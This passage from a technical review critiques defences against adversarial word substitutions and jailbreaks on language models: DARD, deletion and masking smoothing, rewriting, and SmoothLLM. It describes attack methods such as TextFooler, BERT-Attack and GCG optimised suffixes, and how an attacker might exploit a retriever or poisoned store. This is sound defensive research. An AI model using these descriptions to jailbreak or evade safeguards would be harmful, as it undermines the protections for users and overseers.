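Measured against the correct baselines, DARD raised attack accuracy by 9 points with BM25, 22 with SBERT and 7 with Instructor. Clean accuracy rose by 2.9 points with BM25 and 2.0 with SBERT, but fell by 1.9 with Instructor. DARD with Instructor is therefore a second possible trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, though it doesn't appear as one against the printed baseline. It improves overall accuracy once attacks exceed about 21% of inputs, a lower threshold than for deletion. Averaged over the three retrievers, clean accuracy rose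 by one point and attack accuracy by 13.

The paper's headline figure, a 15% reduction in attack success rate, compares DARD using SBERT (58.5%) with the undefended model using BM25 (74.1%), so both the retriever and the store differ. The undefended model using SBERT had a mean attack success rate of 88.2%, so the reduction with the same retriever is 30 points. For BM25 and Instructor, it is 11 points each.

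Surprisingly, SBERT was the worst of the three retrievers under attack without DARD but the best with it. This may be because SBERT places garbled texts close to each other, so an attacked input retrieves more of the altered copies. BM25 could have a similar but cruder effect, because the version in these experiments splits unusual words into fragments, and the fragments of a misspelled input can match those of a misspelled example. Counting how many of the eight demonstrations were altered copies, for clean and for attacked inputs, would test this, but Yu and colleagues don't report that count.

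Such a count would also help explain the clean accuracy. If clean inputs mostly retrieve clean examples, DARD hardly changes their prompts, so there is little reason to expect clean accuracy to fall. A defence that acts only on odd-looking inputs would be attractive for that reason. Training can't be selective in this way because it changes the weights the model uses for every input.

### DARD and adversarial training

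Yu and colleagues write that DARD with SBERT outperforms adversarial training. Its attack success rate is two points lower (58.5% against 60.5%), but accuracy under attack is almost the same for both (30.7% and 30.5%). Nearly all of the difference in success rate comes from the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy, which was three points higher.

On these figures, adversarial training is a better choice than DARD unless more than about 95% of inputs are attacks. DARD did better under TextBugger and BERT-Attack, and adversarial training did better under TextFooler, but each difference is under four points and could easily be due to chance.

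Nevertheless, the evidence that DARD loses little clean accuracy is stronger than the equivalent evidence for adversarial training, because DARD was compared with a proper control, the same retriever with an unaltered store. Adversarial training was not compared with its proper control, a model fine-tuned on clean data alone. If such a model had reached 82%, adversarial training would have lowered clean accuracy by five points, although the table shows a gain of four. If it had reached 75%, the attacked examples would have raised clean accuracy.

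The two methods also differ in retrieval. DARD's prompts contain examples similar to the input, while the fine-tuned model apparently had random ones. A developer could combine a fine-tuned model with retrieved examples, or with DARD's store, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Sampling error and inconsistent counts

Most of the changes in clean accuracy are too small to interpret. On a test set of 277 items, DARD's gain of 2.9 points with BM25 is eight more correct answers, and deletion's loss of 2.3 points is about six fewer. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, as before, the 95% interval for the change in clean accuracy runs from about −2 to +8 points for DARD with BM25, and from −7 to +3 for DARD with Instructor. Even the four-point gain from adversarial training is within the margin of error. These results rule out a very large loss of clean accuracy, but a loss of two or three points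 could go undetected.

The evidence for gains under attack is stronger. With SBERT, accuracy under TextBugger rose from 11.9% to 30.5%, a gain of more than five standard errors even if the two results are treated as independent samples. The weakest gain, with Instructor under the same attack, was from 15.9% to 22.1%, or just under two standard errors. DARD improved accuracy in all nine comparisons (three retrievers, three attacks), so its effect on robustness is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

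These calculations assume that the test set had 277 items, the number in the paper's table of datasets. The description of DARD instead gives 872 test samples, which is the size of the SST-2 test set in the same table. It also gives 7,293 distinct examples after removing duplicates, but RTE has only 2,489 training examples. Both numbers would be possible for SST-2, which has 67,348 training examples, so part of the description may belong to an experiment on another dataset.

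The count of altered texts is also hard to explain. If each attack yields at most one altered text per example, three attacks on 7,293 examples can produce at most 21,879, so 16,206 successes would be a rate of 74%. An attack can succeed only on an example that the model already classifies correctly. The model would therefore have had to classify at least 74% of the examples correctly with a single demonstration, and almost every attack on those examples would have had to succeed. With eight demonstrations, it classified only 70% to 73% of the RTE test items correctly.

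The undefended accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct items out of 277, such as 198 without an attack and 62 under TextBugger, but DARD's do not. Its accuracy of 15.38%, for example, would be 42.6 items out of 277, and no whole number out of 872 gives that percentage either. DARD's figures may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't say so. The number of demonstrations is also slightly uncertain, because one chart in the paper counts examples per label, and eight per label would be sixteen on RTE.

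The paper also makes smaller slips, such as giving DARD with SBERT a clean accuracy of 72.16% in the main text and 74.16% in the appendix. The success rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack match only the higher figure. With the lower figure, the change from SBERT's own baseline would be zero instead of two points. None of these slips affects the ranking of the defences under attack, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a point or two.

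### What the attacker knew

DARD was tested against the same three attacks that produced its altered examples, so the results don't show whether it protects against altered text in general or only against familiar changes. A real defender might not know which attack is coming. In the older LSTM experiment, training against a typo attack gave little protection against TextFooler, and DARD's protection could be just as narrow. A simple test would be to fill the store with TextBugger's misspellings and then attack the model with TextFooler's synonyms.

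The paper also doesn't make clear whether Yu and colleagues reran the attack search against each defence or reused texts that had fooled the undefended model. Reusing texts would have been an easier test for the defences, because the attacker could not respond to the defended model's answers. Either way, the attacker did not deliberately target the retriever.

An attacker who knew about DARD might choose a misspelling that makes the retriever return a stored example with the label he wants, and then rely on the model's tendency to copy labels from close matches. DARD might make this easier, because the store contains many more odd words to match. Someone who could edit the store would have a more direct route. Yu and colleagues tested DARD only against altered inputs, although their experiments had shown that retrieval can make a model more vulnerable to altered demonstrations.

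The stored labels may also be a weakness, because some word substitutions change a text's meaning and make its label wrong. Keeping only the successful attacks makes wrong labels more common, since changing the meaning is one way to change the model's answer. In the heap-leaching item, for instance, substituting the name of a different mining method would make "false" a reasonable answer, but DARD would store the example with the label "true". Wrong labels do more harm in demonstrations that closely resemble the input than in random ones.

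In the main experiments, attacks did the most damage on RTE. With SBERT and no defence, the model got only about 1% of RTE items right under BERT-Attack, but it still got 64% right on SST-2 under TextBugger. A defence has less accuracy to recover on tasks like SST-2, so a small loss of clean accuracy would matter more. DARD's results for one model and one task don't show whether it would be worthwhile on such tasks.

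### Earlier attempts to use altered examples as demonstrations

Before DARD, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) tried putting altered examples in the prompt in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, which had to turn English questions from two datasets, GeoQuery and Scholar, into database queries. An answer counted as correct if the query returned the right result.

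Their alterations were milder than TextFooler's. They made seven altered versions of each test set, using methods such as typos, deleted words, inserted words and full paraphrases. For each question, a program proposed candidates and people picked the best of the ten closest to the original. They did not search for the version most likely to fool the model. Even so, when the prompt had no demonstrations, paraphrases lowered accuracy on GeoQuery from 57.1% to 31.9%, while typos lowered it only to 53.9%.

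Zhuo and colleagues then added altered examples to a prompt with ten ordinary demonstrations for GeoQuery or five for Scholar. As a control, they also tested a prompt with twice as many ordinary demonstrations. They measured robustness as the share of originally correct answers that stay correct after the alteration, which is one minus the attack success rate. In the table, ranges cover the seven kinds of altered demonstration, and all figures are percentages.

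| Demonstrations | GeoQuery, clean | GeoQuery, still correct | Scholar, clean | Scholar, still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37 | 77.28 | 23.08 | 53.10 |
| Ordinary and altered | 73.62–75.51 | 77.32–78.47 | 33.46–35.85 | 52.75–56.58 |
| Twice as many ordinary | 79.67 | 78.74 | 40.32 | 55.97 |

Altered demonstrations made Codex only slightly more robust. They never reduced clean accuracy by more than a point, and on Scholar they raised it by more than ten points. But the control, which doubled the number of ordinary demonstrations, raised clean accuracy by 17 points, so the gain on Scholar shouldn't be read as a benefit of the defence, and the altered demonstrations were a poor use of prompt space.

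Scholar is only an apparent exception. The share of correct answers that stayed correct after the alteration was slightly higher with added paraphrased demonstrations than with twice as many ordinary ones (56.58% against 55.97%). But this share, like attack success rate, counts only questions answered correctly before the alteration. As a proportion of all questions, Codex was correct both before and after on about 20% with paraphrased demonstrations and 23% with twice as many ordinary ones.

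Zhuo and colleagues doubted beforehand that demonstrations could replace adversarial training. A prompt holds few examples, and in-context learning doesn't update the weights, so the model may not learn which features of a text are reliable. Their results fit this view better than the comparison with fine-tuning that inspired DARD.

DARD's larger gains don't necessarily contradict Zhuo and colleagues' results. Zhuo and colleagues picked demonstrations at random and apparently put altered copies in the same prompt as their originals. In DARD, an altered copy replaces an ordinary demonstration, can't appear alongside its original, and is chosen only if it resembles the input. The attacks also differed, and DARD's store contained the exact kinds of change the attacker would use.

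Variety may also be part of the explanation. In another experiment, Zhuo and colleagues grouped the ordinary examples by wording and took one from the centre of each group. With ten demonstrations on Scholar, this raised the share of answers that stayed correct from 55.97% to 62.61%, and clean accuracy from 36.91% to 42.97%. Altered demonstrations had never improved robustness by as much. DARD's limit of one version per example also keeps the prompt varied, although Yu and colleagues introduced it only to undo the repetition caused by the altered copies.

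A later test used classification tasks closer to RTE. In *RoCoIns*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote prompts as computer code, describing the task as a Python class, reasoning that code is less ambiguous than English. They then replaced some of the clean demonstrations with attacked ones, keeping the total at four or six. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo on eight sets of altered texts, including a version of RTE.

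Attacked demonstrations raised average accuracy on the altered texts from 75.82% to 77.20% for text-davinci-003, and from 74.73% to 76.13% for gpt-3.5-turbo. These gains were smaller than the roughly four points that the change to code had already added for each model. More than half of the drop in gpt-3.5-turbo's average attack success rate came from one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. On RTE, the attack success rate stayed at 12.65% for text-davinci-003 and rose from 21.43% to 22.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo.

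Zhang and colleagues report that code-style prompts raised clean accuracy by about half a point, but they give no clean accuracy for the version with attacked demonstrations. Since each attacked demonstration replaced a clean one, a small drop in clean accuracy is quite possible. The Codex experiment didn't test such replacement, because it added altered demonstrations without removing any ordinary ones.

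## Deleting or masking words at random and taking a vote

Unlike DARD, smoothing doesn't need examples of the attacks it defends against. The defender makes many copies of the input, deletes or masks random words in each, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. If the defender deletes enough words, they can prove that no attacker can change the answer by altering up to a certain number of words. The random deletion in the RTE comparison had no such proof.

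### Why deletion also protects against replaced and inserted words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, introduced smoothing by deletion to detect malicious software. Most of the same group, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, then adapted it to text:

1. Delete each word of the input with probability p, independently of the others, and keep the rest in order.
2. Classify the shortened text.
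3. Repeat with fresh random deletions, 1,000 times in their main experiments.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

The defence only needs to delete words at random, even against attackers who replace or insert words, because deletion can turn different texts into the same text. Suppose an attacker changes "a warm and funny film" to "a warm and dreary film". Any copy that loses its fourth word could have come from either version, so the classifier gives it the same label in both cases. If the attacker inserts a word, deleting that word restores the original. The guarantee depends on the overlap between the texts' subsequences, which are what remains after deleting some words. Texts that differ in only a few words share most of their subsequences.

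### The guarantee for r replaced words

Let m be the probability that a copy of the original text with words deleted at random gets the winning label. The attacker replaces r words. We compare the original and altered texts by deleting the same positions from both.

With probability p^r, the deletions remove all r replaced words, and the two shortened texts are identical. With probability 1 − p^r, at least one replaced word survives, and the proof assumes the worst, that every such copy of the altered text gets a wrong label. These bad cases can include at most 1 − p^r of the copies that voted for the winning label on the original. The label's probability on the altered text is therefore at least

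m − (1 − p^r) = m − 1 + p^r

With two possible labels, the winner needs more than half the votes, so its win is safe as long as

p^r > 1.5 − m

The theorem in *CERT-ED* gives the same result. Its condition, p^r > 1 − (m − m′)/2, covers any number of labels by using the runner-up's probability, m′. With two labels, m′ is 1 − m, so the right-hand side becomes 1.5 − m.

If 95% of copies get the winning label, p^r has to exceed 0.55. At a deletion rate p of 0.9, the guarantee covers five replaced words, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. No deletion rate of 50% or less can give a guarantee, because p^r has to exceed 0.5 even when the vote is unanimous (m = 1). A unanimous vote covers only three replaced words at a rate of 80%, six at 90% and thirteen at 95%.

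Insertions and deletions are easier to withstand than replacements. If the attacker inserts r words, the label's probability stays at or above m × p^r, which protects against up to six insertions in the example with p at 0.9. If the attacker deletes r words, it stays at or above 1 − (1 − m)/p^r, which protects against up to 21 deletions. Because replacement is the worst case, a guarantee for r replacements also holds for any mixture of r edits. The certified radius is the largest r for which this guarantee holds.

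Computing m exactly is impractical because a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible deletion patterns. The experiments therefore use a cautious lower bound, estimated from another 4,000 random copies, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only whether the answer changes, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. Some changes should also alter the answer. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a one-line review, a classifier that ignores the change, as certified, makes a mistake.

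### What heavy deletion costs

A useful guarantee requires deleting most of the text, which can lower clean accuracy. At a deletion rate of 90%, a 38-word news item keeps about four words. To measure this effect, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on randomly shortened texts at each deletion rate. These models are trained classifiers, not prompted language models. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, with the median certified radius in brackets, for news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and spam detection (SpamAssassin).

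| Deletion rate | AG News | IMDB | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84 | 93.47 | 98.02 |
| 50% | 94.76 (0) | 94.34 (0) | 98.19 (0) |
| 70% | 94.58 (1) | 93.00 (1) | 98.23 (1) |
| 80% | 93.33 (2) | 89.60 (1) | 97.81 (3) |
| 90% | 91.72 (3) | 88.26 (2) | 97.81 (6) |
| 95% | 87.75 (3) | 85.58 (3) | 97.81 (10) |
| 99% | 25.05 (0) | 68.02 (6) | 84.19 (25) |

The undefended model had the same training on whole texts, so it is a fair control. Deleting up to 70% of the words barely reduced clean accuracy, and deleting 50% raised it by nearly a point on IMDB. But at these rates, the guarantee covers changes to at most one word. On AG News and IMDB, larger guarantees came with a clear loss of clean accuracy. Past a certain rate, the guarantee shrinks as well, because the model no longer labels the copies consistently. At 99%, AG News accuracy was no better than guessing among its four topics.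 This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the copies of an average item contain no words.

### Why long texts lose less

At the same deletion rate, a long text keeps more words than a short one. It also tends to repeat its point. A long complaint about a film usually contains several unfavourable sentences, and any one of them may be enough to classify it correctly. The results by length mostly fit this explanation. At a rate of 90%, the shortest quarter of AG News items (27 words on average) lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy and the longest quarter (51 words) lost 2.8. On LUN, a dataset of unreliable news, the shortest quarter lost 2.1 points and the longest lost 0.2. On IMDB, the three shorter quarters each lost about six points, and only the longest (461 words on average) lost much less, at 2.2 points.

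The task matters at least as much as the length. IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails both average about 230 words, but 90% deletion lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on IMDB and 0.2 on SpamAssassin. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not", while the signs of spam are presumably spread throughout an email.

Entailment would probably suffer more than either. None of these datasets tests it, but if the statement in an RTE item has ten words, 90% deletion leaves one on average. In 35% of copies it leaves none, and the model then can't judge whether the passage supports the statement.

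### Deletion rates that depend on length

If long texts can spare more words, a single rate for all texts is wasteful. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the number of words n:

deletion rate = max(p₀, 1 − k/n)

Here p₀ is the minimum deletion rate and k is roughly the number of words that an average-length text keeps at that rate. With p₀ at 90%, k is 23 for IMDB. Reviews of average length or less lose 90% of their words, as before. Longer reviews all shrink to about 23 words, so a 460-word review loses 95%. A variant, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to search for the number of words to keep in each group.

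The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. The program tries every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r, instead of using one formula, and raises r until some combination could change the label.

The table compares the methods on four datasets. The Yelp task is to predict a star rating from one to five. Each cell gives clean accuracy in per cent, with the mean certified radius in brackets.

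| Method | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 69.25 | 93.48 | 98.02 | 99.16 |
| Fixed rate, 90% | 58.57 (0.75) | 88.26 (2.35) | 97.81 (5.03) | 98.20 (4.94) |
| AdaptDel | 56.98 (0.99) | 87.99 (2.86) | 97.73 (6.25) | 97.88 (5.65) |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.22 (0.77) | 88.06 (2.77) | 96.93 (12.35) | 95.09 (10.69) |

(The paper's own table mislabels the IMDB and SpamAssassin results, but its other tables show which is which.)

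Huang and colleagues say AdaptDel loses little or no clean accuracy. That is roughly true compared with the fixed rate, against which it lost 1.6 points on Yelp and about 0.3 or less elsewhere. Compared with the undefended model, it lost 12 points on Yelp and more than five on IMDB. Star ratings are probably the hardest case because they depend on degrees of praise, and a handful of random words may show that a customer was pleased without showing how pleased. The average guarantee on Yelp was less than one word, which is little protection for a 12-point loss in accuracy.

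AdaptDel+ has more than twice the radius of the fixed rate on SpamAssassin and LUN, but much of this gain may come from deleting more words. In the earlier experiments, a fixed rate of 95% gave a median radius of 10 on both datasets, with clean accuracies of 97.81% and 96.11%. Medians and means are not quite comparable (at 90%, the medians were about one word higher), but a fixed rate of 95% would have been a better control.

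### Accuracy under real attacks

The guarantees cover fewer word changes than attackers usually make. In its original tests, BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about ten words in an average review, while AdaptDel's guarantee on IMDB reviews covered fewer than three on average. Any protection against such an attack therefore has to be measured by experiment.

Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on 200 texts from each of three datasets, and let the attacker query the smoothed model during the search. Besides BERT-Attack, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, they used CLARE and BAE-I, which can insert words as well as replace them. They did not report results for an undefended model in this test, so the last two rows below come from the *CERT-ED* experiment, which used 1,000 reviews and different limits on the attacker. All figures are percentage accuracies on IMDB.

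| Method | Clean | CLARE | BAE-I | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptDel | 86.0–89.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 54.0 |
| Fixed rate | 86.0–88.5 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
| Undefended, 2024 | 94.8 | 50.3 | 28.1 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 30.0 |
| Fixed rate, 2024 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 71.1 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 49.9 |

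AdaptDel did no better than the fixed rate. With 200 reviews, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so none of the differences between the two means much. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that makes small changes to the word embeddings, had higher clean accuracy than either smoothed model but gave little protection against word replacement. Its clean accuracy was the same in every run, while the smoothed models' accuracy varied by up to three points, presumably because the vote is random and these tests used only 100 copies.

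In the 2024 experiment, smoothing lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by 6.9 points and raised accuracy under TextFooler by 46 points, so it improves overall accuracy once such attacks exceed about 13% of inputs. On SpamAssassin, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and raised accuracy under TextFooler from 36.2% to 95.5%, so it improves overall accuracy even if only 1% of emails are attacks. That share is realistic for a spam filter, which makes spam filtering the best case for smoothing among these tasks.

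Some of the accuracies under attack are too high, however, because the 2024 experiment stopped each attack after ten minutes and counted a timeout as a success for the defence. Smoothed models are slow to query, so time limits favour them. On satirical news, every CLARE attack on the smoothed models timed out, so accuracy under attack equalled clean accuracy. The 2025 experiment allowed two hours per text, and the fixed-rate model's accuracy under CLARE on IMDB was 67.5%, compared with 82.3% in 2024.

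### Masking words for a prompted model

All the smoothed classifiers above were trained on shortened texts. *RS-Del* notes that smoothing generally works badly without such training, which is a problem for prompted models because prompting is meant to avoid changing the weights. Damaged input can also hurt a prompted model more if the model has rarely seen text with most of its words missing.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, proposed that the model repair the damage itself. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, published a later version. The method has four steps:

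1. Replace a random share of the input's words with a mask symbol.
2. Prompt the model to fill in the masks so that the sentence is fluent and keeps its meaning.
3. Prompt the same model to classify the completed sentence.
4. Repeat with other random masks and take a vote.

Both papers tested Alpaca, an open model from 2023, on SST-2 film reviews and AG News. The attacker searched for changes to the text that would fool the smoothed model. In the 2023 version, it could change at most 10% of the words. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

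| Method | SST-2, clean | SST-2, DeepWordBug | SST-2, TextBugger | AG News, clean | AG News, DeepWordBug | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 85.0 | 58.5 | 50.5 |
| Masking only | 84.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 | 82.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| Masking and filling in | 90.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

Masking alone lowered clean accuracy by five points on SST-2 and three on AG News, and never raised accuracy under attack by more than three points. When the masked words were also filled in, clean accuracy was about the same as with no defence, and accuracy under attack rose by 10 to 16 points. On AG News, the full method improves overall accuracy once more than 6% to 8% of inputs are attacked.

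Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test set of 200 texts. A one-point change in clean accuracy would then reflect only two texts, far too few to tell a small loss from a small gain. Most gains under attack are about three standard errors or more, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Filling in the masks doesn't break the guarantee. If the original and the altered text produce the same masked copy, the model has the same sentence to complete and classify. But the guarantee needs heavy masking, and when most words are masked, the model may fill them in with a different meaning. Ji and colleagues therefore remove the masks instead of filling them in when the masking rate is above 60%. By the same reasoning as for deletion, a guarantee for two or more words needs a rate above 70%, so the method fills in masks only when the guarantee covers at most one word.

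Random replacement can do more damage than masking, because it adds wrong words as well as removing right ones. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), the clean accuracy of a classifier of combined text and images fell from 100% to 75.7% when smoothing replaced 10% of the text at random, and to 3.8% when it replaced half. Smoothing loses much less clean accuracy when the defender knows where an attack can appear. If the attacker could only add words at the end, smoothing had to replace only words there, and accuracy at the 50% rate was 88.8%. *CluCERT* (2025) instead limits the damage by replacing masked words with words of similar meaning before the vote.

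### Rewriting the whole input

A stronger model can also rewrite the entire text instead of repairing random gaps. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to paraphrase each text, summarise it, and translate it into another language and back. A trained classifier then labelled all three versions, and the final label came from a vote among the three. A rewrite should keep the meaning but remove the odd spellings and word choices on which the attack depends.

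With a BERT classifier on SST-2, clean accuracy rose from 91.70% to 92.06%, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 4.69% to 79.06%. The percentages fit a test set of 277 texts, so the gain in clean accuracy, which the paper presents as an improvement, is a single review. With a RoBERTa classifier on AG News, clean accuracy fell from 94.58% to 92.42% (six texts), while accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.33% to 86.28%. When Jiang and colleagues trained the much smaller GPT-2 to do the rewriting, clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points on SST-2 and 5.8 on AG News, so the quality of the rewriter seems to affect accuracy on ordinary text.

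The accuracy figures under attack probably overstate the defence's robustness, because the attacker searched against the undefended classifier and the defence then rewrote the finished attacks. Such a test can be much easier than a direct attack on the defended model. On IMDB, the fixed-rate deletion model's accuracy was 78.6% on replayed texts that had fooled the undefended model, but 54.0% when TextFooler searched against the smoothed model itself. Rewriting also gives no guarantee of robustness, because two nearly identical inputs may be rewritten differently.

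### The cost in model calls

An undefended classifier needs one call per text. The deletion methods used 1,000 calls for a label and 4,000 more for the certified radius. This is manageable for a small model such as RoBERTa, with which AdaptDel took two to four seconds per text on a data-centre GPU. Deletion also reduces the compute per call, since 1,000 copies with 90% of their words deleted contain only as many words as 100 whole texts.

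A prompted model benefits less from this saving, because every copy needs the same instruction and demonstrations around it. Filling in the masks doubles the number of calls, to two per copy, and Ji and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation. Rewriting needs far fewer calls, with three to the large model for the rewrites and three to the classifier. But anyone using GPT-4o to rewrite each film review three times could instead ask it directly whether the review is favourable, and Jiang and colleagues don't compare their defence with that.

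## Adding random character noise to chat prompts

Noisy copies and a vote can also protect chat models, which write free text instead of choosing a label. The attack here is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse because of its safety training. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed the defence that later inspired the random addition and deletion in the RTE comparison.

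For chat models, ordinary performance and attack success are measured on different prompts. Jailbreaks matter only for harmful requests, as Robey and colleagues point out, so they don't lower a model's accuracy on ordinary questions. To calculate the share of attacks at which a defence breaks even, one must therefore first decide how many wrong answers to ordinary questions are as bad as one harmful answer.

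### How SmoothLLM works

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter q% of the characters in each.
2. Get the model's answer to every copy.
3. Label each answer as a jailbreak or not. For their main attack, Robey and colleagues used a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without one as a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them at random. Otherwise, return one of the other answers at random.

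The test in step 3 also classifies a helpful answer to a harmless question as a jailbreak. This is not a problem, because the vote then returns one of the helpful answers.

SmoothLLM can add three kinds of noise. For the made-up question "What time does the last ferry leave on Sundays?", which has 47 characters, a q of 10% means four alterations:

- Insert adds random characters: "What ti+me does thpe last ferry le2ave on Sun&days?"
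- Swap replaces scattered characters with random ones: "What tKme does the las# ferry lea;e on Sun4ays?"
- Patch replaces a block of neighbouring characters: "What time does the last f%Q8z leave on Sundays?"

The noise covers the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know which part, if any, comes from an attacker.

### Why optimised strings break and sentences mostly survive

The main test used GCG, an attack that adds a machine-optimised string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. Without a defence, it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-13B and 51% on Llama-2-7B. Altering 10% of the characters in the string could reduce these rates to below 1%.

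A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one wrong character can split a word into several unfamiliar tokens. In an ordinary sentence, the model can usually infer the damaged word from the others. "Sun4ays" is still recognisable as "Sundays", and the model has seen many misspellings in training. The optimised string has no meaning, so the model can't infer a damaged part from the rest. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, compare the string to a cheat code, which works only if every important character is right.

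Ordinary sentences can also tolerate only limited noise. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. At 5% the share is about 23%, and at 2% it is about 10%.

### A guarantee that depends on the attack

Robey and colleagues calculated how often SmoothLLM would stop an attack by assuming that the string fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption and found no such sharp limit. For GCG strings on Llama-2-7B, the success rate after i random replacements was roughly

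0.292 e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013

Each additional character replacement stopped about 31% of the attacks that noise could still stop, but 1.3% of attacks seemed to survive any amount of noise. The relaxed assumption is that an attack string still works with probability at most ε after at least k of its characters are changed.

In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the attacker's string. With a q of 10%, SmoothLLM alters 24 characters, and on average ten of these are in the string. They set k to 6 and ε to 5%. The chance that at least six alterations land in the string is 97.8%, so a single copy resists the attack with probability of at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. The vote then succeeds with probability

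Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where α is the probability that one copy resists. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for a success rate of 95%. By this formula, however, two copies already give 99.5%, because a tie counts as a refusal and the attack has to survive in both.

This figure is probably too optimistic, because the 5% is an average over many attacks. If a few strings survive almost any noise, making more copies won't stop them. This guarantee holds only for attacks as fragile as those already measured, whereas the guarantees for random deletion hold for any attacker who changes a limited number of words. It also doesn't cover ordinary answers.

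### Attack success at different settings

The experiments also show how much a second copy helps. With a q of 10% and an N of 2, GCG's success rates in per cent were:

| Model | No defence | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98.0 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |

A q of 5% was enough to halve the success rate on both models, and the rate fell below 1% with swap noise and more than six copies. With few copies, raising q to 20% sometimes increased the measured success rate, because the model replied that the prompt made no sense. The judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained none of the listed refusal phrases.

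These attacks were prepared against undefended models. Robey and colleagues also optimised strings against an approximation of SmoothLLM, since GCG can't work on the real defence directly, and these strings were no more successful. Character noise is much less effective against attacks written as ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested such attacks on six recent open models and measured an average success rate of 13.33% without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM.

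### Performance on ordinary benchmarks

PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge with two possible answers per question. Robey and colleagues report these accuracies in per cent:

| q | N | Llama-2, swap | Llama-2, patch | Vicuna, swap | Vicuna, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| 2% | 2 | 63.0 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| 2% | 10 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
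| 2% | 20 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| 5% | 2 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.2 |
| 5% | 10 | 62.1 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 71.9 |

Accuracy fell at every setting, by about four points in the best case (2% patch noise with 20 copies) and by more than 20 points in the worst. Patch noise did less damage than swap noise, probably because it concentrates the errors in one or two words.

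The results on two other benchmarks aren't reassuring, although the paper describes them as particularly close to the undefended scores. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four choices, the undefended models scored about 33%. With a q of 2% they scored 30% to 34%, and with 5% they scored 23% to 29%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements, can't show much of a loss because the undefended models scored only 52% to 53% on a two-way task.

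The best robustness results and these benchmark results come from different settings. For their headline figures, Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of q and N, with q as high as 20%, and plotted the one with the lowest attack success. The closest match to the benchmark settings is a separate test with a q of 5% and ten copies, in which GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 58% to 1%. At that setting, Vicuna's PIQA accuracy was 9 to 11 points below its undefended score.

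### What voting repairs, and what it costs

Suppose a model answers a question correctly without noise, but wrongly on 30% of noisy copies. If the errors are independent, a majority vote among eleven copies is wrong only about 8% of the time. The right answer can still win because the noise makes different words unreadable in different copies.

Two copies that disagree have no majority, so accuracy at N = 2 is roughly that of a single noisy copy. On PIQA, going from two copies to 20 raised Llama-2's accuracy under 5% patch noise from 58.0% to 70.3%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost to noise. Extra copies didn't help on OpenBookQA, presumably because the individual answers were little better than guesses.

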